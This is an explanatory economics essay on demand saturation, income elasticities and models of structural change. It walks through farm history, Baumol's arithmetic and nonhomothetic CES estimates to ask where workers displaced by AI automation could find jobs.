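# Demand Saturation and Where People Will Work After AI Automation

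## What demand saturation is and why it matters for jobs

Demand saturation is the state in which people buy little or no more of a good when their income rises or its price falls. Food is the standard example, and American farming is the standard case of what happens to workers when their industry's product gets cheap and demand for it is nearly saturated. Agriculture's share of the US workforce fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 21.5 percent in 1930, 4 percent in 1970 and 1.9 percent in 2000, while output rose (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005, *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*). The typical farm worker in 2000 produced more than fifteen times as much as one in 1900, according to *Historical Statistics of the United States*. Between 1948 and 2023, farm output grew by about 1.5 percent a year, enough to triple it, while labor input fell by 76 percent, according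 to the US Department of Agriculture's data series *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*.

Farm employment fell because demand for food grew more slowly than farmers' productivity. If people had wanted fifteen times as much food, the same number of farmers could have stayed and grown it. Instead, Americans bought somewhat more food, and better food, and spent the rest of their growing incomes on other things. Food's share of disposable income fell from 16.8 percent in 1960 to 9.9 percent in 2000, according to USDA's *Average share of income spent on total food in the United States*, and has changed little since.

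A good's expenditure share is the fraction of total consumer spending that goes to it. Its income elasticity is the percentage change in demand when income rises by one percent and prices stay fixed. Goods with an income elasticity above one are called luxuries, and their expenditure share grows as people get richer, while goods with an elasticity below one are called necessities, and their share shrinks. In 2024, according to USDA's *Food Prices and Spending* (2026), the poorest fifth of US households spent an average of $5,498 on food, or 33.0 percent of their pre-tax income, and the richest fifth spent $16,989, or 6.4 percent. The richest households therefore had about sixteen times the income but spent only about three times as much on food, which implies an income elasticity of roughly 0.4. This estimate is crude because richer households also have more people to feed, but it is far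 enough below one to classify food as a necessity.

Price elasticity is the percentage by which demand for a good rises when its price falls by one percent. It matters for jobs because cheaper production usually means a lower price. If output per worker doubles and the price halves, people must buy twice as much for the industry to keep all its workers, which requires a price elasticity of about one. A fully saturated good has price and income elasticities at or near zero.

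Very few goods are saturated in that strict sense, and how saturated a good looks depends on how narrowly one defines it. Calories come close, since the US food supply already provides about 3,900 per person per day by USDA's count. Demand for meals cooked by others is further from saturation. Between 1997 and 2025, spending on food eaten out rose from 4.3 to 4.9 percent of disposable income, while spending on food eaten at home fell from 6.1 to 4.8 percent. Jobs shifted along with spending, and by 2022 farms provided about 2.6 million jobs, or 1.2 percent of US employment, while restaurants, bars and other food services provided 12.7 million, according to *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment* (Kassel, 2023). Treating "food" as a single good would hide both the near-saturation of calories and much of the re-employment in food services.

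Structural change is the long-run movement of spending and employment between sectors such as farming, manufacturing and services. Reabsorption occurs when displaced workers find paid work elsewhere in the economy. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, manufacturing employed 7.4 percent of American workers in 2025, while private health care and social assistance employed 13.7 percent. Health care and social assistance supplied 4.7 million of the 16.7 million jobs the economy added between 2015 and 2025.

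The move from farms to other work was uneven. During the Depression, Dimitri and colleagues note, farm incomes were low even by the standards of the time and there were few jobs off the farm, so the federal government supported crop prices. The mass move off farms came later, when the cities were hiring. More people left farms in the 1950s alone than lived on farms in 2000. Cheap food reduced the need for farm workers in both periods, but only in the second were there enough other jobs for them.

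### Why workers leave the industry that improves

Saturation is one reason workers leave an industry whose productivity is rising. The American economist William Baumol made another reason famous. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divided the economy into activities whose productivity rises steadily and activities, such as teaching or live music, whose productivity barely rises at all. An example with a tiny economy shows what follows from this difference.

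Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 50 make goods and 50 provide services. Each produces one unit, so people consume 50 units of goods and 50 of services. Now productivity in goods doubles. If people still want equal amounts of both, the economy needs two service workers for every goods worker. Employment in goods falls from 50 to about 33, employment in services rises to about 67, and everyone consumes a third more of both.

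Services have also become more expensive relative to goods. A haircut that once cost the same as one manufactured item now costs as much as two, though the barber works exactly as before, because the barber's wage has to keep up with what a factory worker can earn. This is called the Baumol effect. Sectors with slow productivity growth become relatively more expensive, and they often take a rising share of spending and jobs. In this example, services go from half of all spending to two thirds.

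The outcome depends entirely on how people respond to the cheaper goods, as the same economy shows under three different assumptions.

| What buyers do after goods productivity doubles | Workers in goods | Workers in services | Goods consumed | Services consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the change) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Consume goods and services in equal amounts | 33 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Want no more than 50 goods (saturation) | 25 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
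| Keep spending half their money on each | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

In the table's equal-amounts case, goods production loses a third of its workers even though people buy a third more goods, so a shrinking workforce does not prove that demand has saturated. If buyers respond strongly enough to the lower price, as in the bottom row, no workers have to move. These cases differ in the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one good with another when relative prices change. It is zero in the equal-amounts case and one in the bottom row. When it is below one, the good that becomes relatively more expensive takes a larger share of spending.

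Baumol concluded from this arithmetic that growth would keep slowing as nearly all workers ended up in the sector whose productivity does not improve. A second doubling of goods productivity leaves 20 workers in goods and 80 in the other sector, and raises consumption by 20 percent. A third doubling leaves 11 workers in goods and raises consumption by only 11 percent.

For employment, though, the picture is a cheerful one. All 100 people have work in every row. That result comes from an assumption I have not yet stated

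Workers displaced by automation can move to other jobs as long as people spend their whole income and still want something that takes a person to provide. But suppose 100 workers each produce one good or service, 50 of each. If productivity doubles for both and people want no more than they already had, 50 workers can supply everything. Either the other 50 have nothing to do, or all 100 work half as long.

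### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) foresaw something close to demand saturation. He predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He also popularized the phrase "technological unemployment", meaning that people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He thought this was a temporary problem of adjustment, and a sign that humanity was on the way to solving its economic problem.

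Keynes's argument divides human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbors have. He expected rich societies to satisfy these, perhaps quite soon, after which people would prefer to devote their energies to other things. People feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs puts them above others. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, since they grow as the general standard of living rises.

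Keynes's fifteen-hour week follows from the first half of this argument, and it was both a forecast of leisure and a way to ration scarce work. He thought most people would still want some work to be contented, so he proposed sharing what remained in three-hour shifts. Four years before his 2030 date, the average American private-sector work week is about 34 hours, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed.

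Keynes gave the second class of needs only a few lines, but they matter a good deal more for jobs than he allowed. If people keep competing for superiority, they will keep spending, and total demand need never saturate. Whether that spending employs anyone depends on what they buy. A rich buyer who tries to outdo the neighbors with a hand-sewn suit pays a tailor, while one who buys beachfront land mostly pays its previous owner.

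### Employment, wages and the labor share

"Will there be work?" runs together three outcomes that can move in different directions. Employment is how many people have paid work, or how many hours they work. Wages are what an hour of that work buys. The labor share is the fraction of national income paid to workers, as opposed to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. The three fit together in one line:

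labor share = (hourly pay × hours worked) ÷ total income

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and an income of 100, of which workers receive 60. Automation raises income to 1,000, and workers receive 200. They all still have jobs and their average pay has more than tripled, but the labor share has fallen from 60 percent to 20. If instead half the workers lose their jobs and the other half, say a set of star performers, receive the whole 60 out of 100, the labor share stays at 60 percent.

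Recent American data show a mild version of the first pattern. In the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), real hourly pay in the nonfarm business sector was 0.7 percent higher than a year earlier, and hours worked were unchanged from the previous quarter. The labor share was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947 and down from about 65 percent in the early 1950s. AI cannot be the main cause of this long decline, which began in the 1980s in many rich countries. But the figures show that pay can rise and hours can hold steady while workers' share of output shrinks.

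### What has to hold for displaced workers to find work

Saturation in one industry, then, settles very little by itself. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence, tie the effect on jobs to how much cheaper production raises demand, in the same industry or in others, how much of the work machines take over, and whether new tasks appear. For workers whose own industry no longer needs them, that can be spelled out as a chain of conditions:

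1. Somebody receives the gains from cheaper production, as lower prices, higher pay or higher profits, and spends them.
2. The people with the money still want more of something.
3. Supplying it takes human labor somewhere along the way. The measure here is labor content, the part of a dollar spent on a good that ends up as pay anywhere in its supply chain.
4. Machines do not soon take over that work as well, unless buyers care that a person does it.
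5. The displaced workers can get those jobs, and the jobs pay enough to be worth taking.

All five have to hold, at least in part, and if one holds only weakly, it limits how many workers the others can help. In twentieth-century America they mostly held. Food got cheaper, and households spent the savings on cars, houses and medical care, which took many people to make or provide. Tractors did not automate work in hospitals or schools, but AI may raise productivity in the same sectors where former farm workers and their children found jobs. That is the main reason for caution about the comparison.

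The last condition gets less attention than it should. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most economic models compare the economy before a change with the economy after it has settled, and leave out the unemployment and mismatched skills in between. Even a correct forecast of where the jobs will be in thirty years can be little help to a fifty-year-old translator.

Economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell set out the leading positions in spring 2026. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects that as AI makes standardized products cheap, spending and jobs in rich countries will move toward the "relational sector", the goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, published by Forethought, Trammell expects that labor's share of income will probably fall toward zero in the long run, because people's taste for human-made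 things will only slow the decline.

Imas and Trammell disagree less than they seem to. Imas says that labor's share of income may shrink, and Trammell takes no stand on whether wages will rise in absolute terms. Nurses and teachers could make up a growing part of the workforce, at rising pay, while most of the world's income went to the owners of machines. The two do disagree about how small labor's share can get. Imas thinks people's wish for human involvement will keep it substantial, while Trammell thinks machines will keep producing new things that people would rather buy.

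## Choose a model of how spending changes as people get richer

Any forecast of where displaced workers will go depends on an assumption about what people buy when they have more money. The simplest assumption is that a household ten times as rich buys ten times as much of everything. Economists call such preferences homothetic, and most models of automation and growth use them because they are convenient. As Trammell notes in his Forethought essay, a modeler can coherently add up different purchases into one quantity called "consumption" only if everyone has the same, homothetic preferences. But the assumption rules out saturation, because a household with homothetic preferences spends the same share of its budget on food however rich it gets.

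The alternative is nonhomothetic preferences, under which people divide their budgets differently as they get richer, even at fixed prices. Four of the models economists have written down matter for re-employment. They differ mostly in the shape they give to Engel curves (the relation between a household's income and its spending on one good) at incomes far above today's. Nobody has data on spending at those incomes, so any long-run forecast depends heavily on the choice of model.

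### A ceiling on what goods can do for people

The most optimistic case for labor comes from a function that Trammell uses to argue against his own conclusion:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Here u is utility, a measure of how well off a person is. K is the quantity of things machines make, L is the quantity of things only people can provide, and e is the constant 2.718. As K grows, the first term rises toward 10 but never passes it, and the second term rises toward 1 in the same way as L grows. The function looks unfavorable to workers, because human-provided goods can add at most one point out of eleven and a person with enough machine-made goods can do without them.

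The marginal utility of a good is the gain from one more unit of it. For machine-made goods that is 10e^−K, and for human-provided goods it is e^−L. Buyers adjust their purchases until prices are proportional to marginal utilities, because otherwise they could gain by buying less of one good and more of the other. Spending on a good is its price times its quantity, so

labor's share of spending = Le^−L ÷ (Le^−L + 10Ke^−K)

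If L stays at 1, because human time per person is limited, while machines produce more and more, the human part of the formula stays at 0.37. The machine part is 3.68 at K = 1, so labor gets 9 percent of spending. At K = 3 the machine part has fallen to 1.49 and labor gets 20 percent. Labor's share reaches 52 percent at K = 5 and 99 percent at K = 10. By then people own ten times as many machine-made goods as at the start but spend only about 1 percent of their money on them, because the price of those goods relative to human work has fallen by a factor of about 8,000.

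Trammell shows that the result holds for any machine term that increases with diminishing returns and has an upper limit, so it doesn't depend on the numbers 10 and 1. Whether spending on machine-made goods grows or shrinks depends on how fast people tire of more of them. If marginal utility falls by more than half each time K doubles, total spending on these goods shrinks. If it falls by exactly half, as it does with logarithmic utility, spending stays constant, and if it falls by less than half, spending grows. The same calculation with three different machine terms shows how much the outcome depends on this rate.

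| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Labor's share with 10(1 − e^−K) | Labor's share with 10 log K | Labor's share with 10√K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 20% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 52% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 99% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

In all three columns, an extra unit of machine-made goods always makes people a little better off, so nobody is ever fully saturated. Yet labor ends up with nearly all income in one column and almost none in another. Trammell doubts the first column as a forecast, mainly because he expects inventions to keep raising the limit on how much people can benefit from machine-made goods.

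The same function also makes human-provided goods a luxury, independently of their scarcity. Trammell's example has five units of machine-made goods and one unit of human-provided goods per person, with an average budget of 1. The market then clears at prices of about 0.1 per machine-made unit and 0.5 per human-provided unit. At those prices, people buy four machine-made units before they buy any human-provided goods, so someone with a budget below 0.38 buys only machine-made goods. The average buyer spends about half their budget on human-provided goods, a buyer with ten times the average budget spends about 81 percent, and the share levels off near five sixths for the extremely rich.

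### Basic needs first

The Stone–Geary model, named after the economists Richard Stone and Roy Geary, starts with the poor. A household must first buy a fixed minimum of some basic good. It then divides the rest of its budget in the same proportions, however much is left.

Suppose the minimum amount of food costs 10, and a household spends 20 percent of its remaining income on more and better food. With an income of 20, it spends 12 on food, or 60 percent. With an income of 100, the food share is 28 percent, and with an income of 1,000 it is 20.8 percent. The share never falls below 20 percent, so spending shifts toward other goods quickly at first but hardly at all once the household is rich.

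The elasticity formula shows the same fading. In the two-good version in *New Demand Economics* (2025), the income elasticity of the luxury is

income ÷ (income − cost of the minimum)

That comes to 2 at an income of 20, 1.11 at an income of 100 and 1.01 at an income of 1,000. Over the same range, the elasticity of food rises from 0.33 to 0.96. So the model implies that a very rich household's demand for food grows almost in proportion to its income, which is the opposite of saturation.

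*Endogenous structural transformation in economic development* (2020) uses a more general form, which adds a constant to the quantity of every good. A negative constant works as a minimum requirement. A positive constant works as a stock the household already has, so the good is a luxury that the household starts buying only once its income is high enough. In *Beyond Balanced Growth*, Kongsamut, Rebelo and Xie (2001) used preferences of this family to explain how labor can leave agriculture while the economy as a whole grows steadily. But the constants stay the same size as incomes rise, so they have less and less effect on how households divide their spending.

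Whether this is a serious fault depends on the period studied. *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2013) found that Stone–Geary preferences fit American consumer spending since 1947 well. *A Theory of Structural Change That Can Fit the Data* (Alder, Boppart and Müller, 2022) used data for the United States, Britain and Australia from 1900 to 2014 and for Canada from 1926. In the United States, spending per person rose more than eighteenfold relative to the price of manufactured goods, and the share of food and drink bought for home use fell from 41 to 7 percent of private consumption. Stone–Geary preferences underpredicted declines of this kind. In Canada, the food share fell by 16.0 percentage points between 1950 and 2014, but the model predicted a fall of only 10.5.

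The model misses because its minimum can't be set high enough to keep income effects strong in the later, richer decades. The estimation raised the food minimum to the highest value allowed, which is the lowest food consumption in the data, but income effects were still too weak. A large enough minimum would have been more food than some of these people actually ate.

Stone–Geary builds a bias into forecasts about AI. It implies that further growth in rich countries would barely shift the mix of spending unless relative prices change.

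### Wants in order of priority

In the third model, people satisfy their wants one after another. Foellmi and Zweimüller (2008), in *Structural change, Engel's consumption cycles and Kaldor's facts of economic growth*, rank all possible goods from the most urgent to the least. Each has a saturation level s, past which more of it adds nothing. A household with a given income buys the first N goods on the list and none of the rest. If all goods cost the same, the amount it buys of good number i is

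c(i) = s × [1 − (i/N)^γ]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how steeply priority falls down the list. As the household gets richer, N rises in proportion to its spending. Each good therefore goes through a life cycle, and its income elasticity at any moment is γ(i/N)^γ ÷ [1 − (i/N)^γ]. With γ set at one half, the cycle looks like this.

| Income, as a multiple of the income at which people first buy the good | Amount bought, as a share of the saturation level | Income elasticity |
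|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11% | 4.2 |
| 2.25 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 25 | 80% | 0.13 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.06 |

The good begins as an extreme luxury and ends close to saturated. Its share of the budget peaks when its income elasticity falls to one, at 2.25 times the starting income, and is about a sixteenth of that peak by the time income has risen a hundredfold. Foellmi and Zweimüller treat the goods at the top of the list as farm products, those in the middle as manufactures and the rest as services. Their simulated economy reproduces the pattern seen in most industrial countries, where farm employment falls, service employment rises, and manufacturing employment rises and then falls.

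In this model, new goods keep total demand from saturating. Without them, Foellmi and Zweimüller stress, people would become increasingly satiated with existing goods and demand would fall behind productivity. In an extended version, firms have to pay to invent each new good, and they invent more when they expect growth to be fast, because they expect the market for a new product to expand quickly. More invention in turn raises growth, so expectations of fast or slow growth can both be self-fulfilling. If priorities fall steeply enough down the list of goods, the same economy can settle at either a high or a low growth rate, and under some conditions it stagnates. This is one of the few formal accounts of how saturation could hold back a whole economy rather than one industry.

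In this model, demand for human services saturates too. A massage or a private tutor would start as a luxury and follow the same path as refrigerators. Whether displaced workers are reabsorbed depends on the next item in the ranking and whether it takes people to supply it, and the ranking doesn't include that information. Foellmi and Zweimüller assume that every good uses the same mix of machines and labor. That was harmless for their purpose, but forecasting the effects of automation requires knowing how the mix differs between goods.

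### Income effects that do not fade

Nonhomothetic CES is the model that most recent work on structural change builds on or argues with. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution, because that elasticity is the same at every income. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, brought these preferences into the theory of economic growth. Their central equation compares the expenditure shares of any two goods, i and j:

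log(share of i ÷ share of j) = (1 − σ) × log(price of i ÷ price of j) + (1 − σ) × (εᵢ − εⱼ) × log C + a constant

σ is the elasticity of substitution, C is an index of real consumption, and each good has its own income parameter ε. (ε is not itself an elasticity, though it determines one.) The first term is the price effect, and when σ is below one it produces the Baumol effect. The second term is the income effect, and it is proportional to log C without limit. Every doubling of real consumption moves the ratio of the two shares by the same percentage, whether the people involved are Indian villagers or American millionaires.

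In a made-up example with two sectors, σ is 0.5, and the income parameter is 1 for machine-made goods and 1.5 for human services, which start at 20 percent of spending. If relative prices do not change, human services rise to 31 percent of spending when real consumption grows tenfold, 44 percent when it grows a hundredfold, and 58 percent when it grows a thousandfold. They also reach 58 percent if consumption grows only tenfold but human services become ten times as expensive relative to machine-made goods. In this example, a tenfold change in relative prices changes the log of the ratio of spending on human services to spending on machine-made goods by twice as much as a tenfold change in real consumption does.

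The income elasticity of good i in this model is

ηᵢ = σ + (1 − σ) × εᵢ ÷ ε̄

where ε̄ is the average of all the income parameters, weighted by each good's share of spending. When σ is below one, a good is a luxury if its parameter is above that average. But the average moves. As people get richer they spend more on high-parameter goods, ε̄ rises, and every good's elasticity drifts down. In the made-up case, the elasticity of human services falls from 1.18 when they have 20 percent of the budget to 1.08 when they have 58 percent. Comin and colleagues draw the general lesson that no good is a luxury by its nature. Whether it is one depends on what else is in the budget.

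In any model in which people spend their whole budget, income elasticities weighted by expenditure shares must average exactly one, because a one percent larger budget means one percent more total purchases. This limits how long a sector can remain a luxury as its share of spending grows. Suppose the relational sector takes 20 percent of spending and has an income elasticity of 2. Everything else must then average 0.75, which is plausible. At 50 percent of spending, an elasticity of 2 would require demand for everything else not to grow at all. At 60 percent, it would require people to buy less of other things as they got richer.

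So a forecaster cannot take a high elasticity measured while a sector is small and keep using it as the sector grows. With the parameter values that Comin and colleagues use in their simulations, for example, the income elasticity of services in the United States falls from 1.08 to 1.04 between 1950 and 2000 only because services grew from 51 to 70 percent of the economy. Services keep growing faster than the rest of the economy, but by a shrinking margin, and most of what looks like slowing demand is a mechanical result of their larger share.

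### How well the models fit the past

Comin and colleagues compared nonhomothetic CES with two other models, Stone–Geary and PIGL (price-independent generalized linearity), using data from 39 countries, from Ghana and India to the United States, with an average of 42 years for each. In PIGL, as in nonhomothetic CES, income effects persist as people get richer, but PIGL allows only two groups of goods with different income elasticities. All three models had the same number of parameters to estimate. The researchers tested how well each model predicted the employment shares of agriculture, manufacturing and services after subtracting each country's own average for each sector. This kept average differences between countries, such as Ghana's larger share of farm workers than Japan's, from counting toward a model's fit.

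Nonhomothetic CES explained 29 percent of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.29), Stone–Geary 14 percent and PIGL 13 percent. Stone–Geary failed in the rich countries for the reason Alder and colleagues also found. In the American data, the terms meant to produce its income effects never exceed 0.1 percent of total spending. PIGL followed the rise of services better, but it had to treat agriculture and manufacturing as one bundle whose internal proportions do not respond to income, which poorly describes a country moving out of agriculture.

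The model's fit of 0.29 is twice that of the alternatives, but it still leaves 71 percent of the movement within countries to other causes, such as trade, policy and measurement error. The stability of the model's income effects is better support for it. When Comin and colleagues split a sample of rich countries at its median income, they could not reject the hypothesis that income had the same effect on relative spending in both halves. They also estimated the model on household surveys from the United States and India and got similar income parameters, even though food made up 52 percent of spending in the Indian sample and 12 percent in the American one.

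Alder and colleagues raise a different difficulty. Income effects last throughout their century of data, but a good can change from a luxury to a necessity. Manufactured goods are a luxury for the United States in the early decades and a necessity later. At a single point in time, they are also a luxury for poorer American households and a necessity for richer ones. The paper's own model, called intertemporally aggregable preferences, allows for this change. It predicted a fall of 15.6 points in the Canadian food share, against an actual fall of 16.0. The paper compares the model with Stone–Geary and PIGL, which are special cases of it, so the result does not show whether it fits better than nonhomothetic CES. Nonhomothetic CES can also produce some of the same reversal, because manufacturing's parameter can be above the average across sectors when people spend a lot on food and below it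 once services dominate their spending.

Nonhomothetic CES is the sensible default for projecting the mix of spending across broad sectors over a few decades. Its practical drawback is that rich and poor households respond differently, so their combined purchases generally can't be treated as those of one average household. *Aggregation and Closed-Form Results for Nonhomothetic CES Preferences* (2023) gives conditions under which they can. For a single product, Foellmi and Zweimüller's life-cycle model is more realistic, since demand for goods such as cars and televisions does saturate. There is little reason to trust any one model at incomes twenty or a hundred times today's, so it is better to run a forecast under several, with the bounded and logarithmic functions as the outer cases. A conclusion about jobs that holds under all of them can be stated with some confidence.

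### Which sectors last

Comin and colleagues also work out what happens if growth goes on forever. Their Proposition 1 says which sectors still employ a non-negligible fraction of workers in the long run, and it reduces to a contest between two numbers. Take each sector's growth in output per worker, from better technology and more capital together, and divide it by the sector's income parameter:

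score = growth in output per worker ÷ ε

This approximation works when growth rates are small. The exact version raises one plus the growth rate to the power 1/ε. When σ is below one, every sector's share of spending and employment shrinks toward zero except that of the sector with the lowest score. The other sectors' output still rises, but their products become so cheap that they take up almost none of the budget, as has nearly happened with food.

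A sector can have a low score because its productivity grows slowly, which makes its product increasingly expensive, or because it has a high income parameter, which means people want more of its product as they get richer. A high income parameter can offset fast productivity growth. A sector with productivity growth of 2 percent a year and a parameter of 2 has the same score as one with growth of 1 percent and a parameter of 1, so both keep a share of employment in the long run. Equal scores are a coincidence, though, and normally one sector's share tends to 100 percent. In Comin and colleagues' simulation, the scores are about 1.4 for services, 1.9 for manufacturing and 70 for agriculture, so the employment share of services tends to 100 percent.

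If output per worker in a sector does not grow at all, as in live performance by human musicians, the sector's score is zero, because zero divided by any positive income parameter is zero. That is the lowest possible score, so the sector survives in the long run even if people regard it as a necessity and want only a little more of it each year. This is the strongest formal statement of the hope that human work will keep its place in an automated economy. It requires only that buyers find human work hard to replace, not that they have a special taste for human company.

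With σ above one, the sector with the highest score comes to dominate instead. The sector with no productivity growth still has a score of zero, but now it is certain to disappear, even if its income elasticity is high, because buyers switch to other sectors as its price rises. The whole result therefore depends on whether σ is above or below one.

Comin and colleagues estimate σ below one, and their simulation uses 0.5. But their estimates are for substitution between agriculture, manufacturing and services, which people cannot easily replace with one another. The AI question is often about substitution within a service, such as between a human tutor and a software tutor, or a human accountant and an automated one. Many buyers would switch for a modest difference in price, which suggests a σ well above one. An optimist who applies the sector estimate to human and machine versions of the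 same service is assuming that buyers will not readily switch.

The proposition also describes a very distant future. Suppose human services start at 10 percent of spending, their output per worker never grows, σ is 0.5 and income parameters are equal. Human services would then take about 90 years to reach half of all spending if productivity elsewhere grows by 5 percent a year, or about 17 years if it grows by 30 percent. At either rate, the shift would do little for workers who lose their jobs in the first decade.

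### Why none of these models settles the AI case

Even a perfect model of spending would stop one step short of jobs. In the model of Comin and colleagues, firms in each sector combine capital and labor by a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula under which wages always take the same fraction of a sector's revenue. The number of workers in a sector is then

workers = fixed labor fraction × sector's spending ÷ wage

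In the simulation, labor receives two thirds of revenue in all three sectors, however cheap machines get. Workers therefore move between sectors in proportion to spending, but no sector can become less dependent on people. This was a fair simplification for explaining how the postwar economy moved from farms to offices. Applied to AI, it rules out automation, which lowers workers' share of revenue.

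Suppose services and goods each take half of spending, and workers receive 70 percent of what people spend on services and 50 percent of what they spend on goods. Labor then gets 60 percent overall. If services grow to 90 percent of spending and those fractions stay the same, labor's share rises to 68 percent, and a forecaster using the model would report that structural change favors workers. But if automation cuts labor's fraction to 10 percent in both sectors over the same period, labor's overall share falls to 10 percent, even though the spending forecast was correct.

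Trammell's function goes to the opposite extreme, with one good made without labor and another made only with labor. Most real purchases combine labor with other inputs, in proportions that are changing. Comin and colleagues mention an extension of their framework by Luis Felipe Sáenz, calibrated to South Korea, in which each sector's reliance on capital changes over time. An AI forecast needs this kind of production model, in which labor fractions can fall, sharply in some services, while demand keeps growing.

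## Measure how demand responds to income

How far spending will move toward services as people get richer depends on income elasticities, which economists estimate from two kinds of data. Household surveys compare richer and poorer families who face similar prices. Country panels follow economies over decades, as incomes and prices change together. Both give food the lowest elasticity and services the highest, but they differ on the size of the gap. Estimates for services in a rich country range from barely above 1 to 1.2.

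### From a survey to an elasticity

The main American source is the Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which interviewers ask households what they bought over the past three months, for up to four quarters in a row. Researchers can compare a household's spending on a good with its income, but income in a single year is a poor guide to what people can afford. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), the poorest fifth of households had an average pre-tax income of $18,125 and spent $37,935, while the richest fifth had $286,188 and spent $159,512. Many people in the bottom group are retirees living on savings, students, or workers who have had a bad year. People at the top pay more tax and save more.

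Total spending has an elasticity of only about 0.5 with respect to pre-tax income, so nearly every good would look like a necessity if demand were measured against pre-tax income. Economists therefore usually measure demand against total spending, and most published "income elasticities" are calculated this way. They describe how people divide their spending among goods and leave out saving.

Using total spending can also mislead, because one large purchase can distort a quarter's total. Suppose two families each earn $80,000 after tax and normally spend $15,000 a quarter, including $2,000 on groceries. If one buys a $30,000 car, its total spending that quarter is three times the other's, but its grocery bill is the same. A simple comparison would give groceries an elasticity of zero and cars a very large one. A family that forgets to report its restaurant meals causes a similar error, because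 the omission lowers both its recorded restaurant spending and its recorded total.

Income solves this, because buying a car or forgetting a meal does not change it. Economists use income as an instrument, meaning a variable that predicts total spending but has nothing to do with the errors in it. They compare families at different incomes and divide one gap by another:

elasticity = percentage gap in spending on the good ÷ percentage gap in total spending

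If families with 10 percent more income spend 6 percent more in total and 2.2 percent more on groceries, the elasticity of groceries is 2.2 / 6, or about 0.37. The two families above have the same income, so the car no longer distorts the estimate.

The method assumes that income affects purchases of a good only by changing how much people can spend. That is doubtful for restaurants, since people with high salaries often have little time to cook. Researchers usually adjust for age, household size and the number of earners. This removes some of the problem, but probably not all.

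### Three sectors

Comin and colleagues used this method on quarterly data for urban American households from 1999 to 2010, with after-tax income and income group as instruments. They also needed a way around a gap in the data, because nobody observes C, the index of real consumption in their model. Their solution was to set the income parameter of manufactured goods to one and work backward from what households spend on them:

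log C = log(total spending ÷ price of manufactures) + log(share spent on manufactures) ÷ (1 − σ)

The last term corrects for the prices of everything else. When σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below one, cheap food and services leave a larger share of the budget for manufactures, so a large manufactures share is a sign that the household's money bought more. Comin and colleagues then used C to estimate how the ratio of services to manufactures, or of food to manufactures, changes with real consumption. To stop local booms from distorting the price effects, they predicted the prices in each household's region from prices in other regions.

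The table sets the resulting elasticities beside those from the 39-country panel.

| Whose demand | Agriculture | Manufacturing | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US household, 1999–2010 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Average country and year in the panel | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Tanzania, 2000 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Netherlands, 2000 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

In the household data, agriculture means groceries, and services include rent, utilities, health care and restaurant meals. The American households spent about 12 percent of their budgets on groceries, 27 percent on manufactures and 61 percent on services. Weighted by those shares, the three elasticities average 1.00, as they must.

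The difference between 1.20 and 1.04 is large enough to change a forecast. If total spending doubled at fixed prices and the elasticity stayed the same, services would rise from 61 percent of the budget to about 70 percent with an elasticity of 1.20, but to only about 63 percent with 1.04. The Dutch figure is low partly because services already make up most of the Dutch budget.

But estimated income effects are weaker in the panel than in the survey. The income parameter for services exceeds that for manufacturing by 0.21 in the panel and by 0.65 in the simplest version of the household estimates. The panel estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.67, so the true difference could be the same in both. Forecasters still have reason to lean toward the lower figure, because the panel follows the same economies as they grow, which is what they are trying to forecast.

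Comin and colleagues inferred demand in the panel from employment, relying on their model's fixed labor fractions. If factories automated faster than offices, they could have mistaken some of the resulting shift in jobs for a growing taste for services. They got similar parameters when they used each sector's value added (its sales minus the inputs it buys from others) instead of its jobs, so this error is less likely to be serious for the past. It would be a larger risk in data from a period of rapid AI adoption.

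### Do the curves flatten?

If rich people were running out of things to want from the service sector, income would affect their spending on services less than it affects poorer people's. Comin and colleagues tested this by splitting American households at the median income. The income parameter of services exceeded that of manufacturing by 0.75 among households below the median and by 0.59 among those above it. That difference is well within the margin of error, as is the difference between the years before and after 2005.

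This evidence is weaker than it seems. With standard errors of 0.19 and 0.16, the data are also consistent with an income effect less than half as strong among richer households. The test would detect a curve that goes flat halfway up the American income distribution, but would probably miss one that bends gradually.

The agreement Comin and colleagues found between India and the United States covers a much wider range of incomes. Indian households in the surveys of 2007 to 2012 spent 21 percent of their budgets on services, about a third of the American share. The Indian data have no reliable prices, so the researchers compared households only with others in the same region, period and income group, assuming these faced the same prices. This method measures only the relative sizes of the income effects. The gap in income effects between services and manufacturing was 0.78 times the gap between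 manufacturing and agriculture in India, and 0.80 times in the United States.

A narrower test within India was less informative. For services among poorer households, the estimated effect was 0.69 with a standard error of 0.53, which is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or one twice as large.

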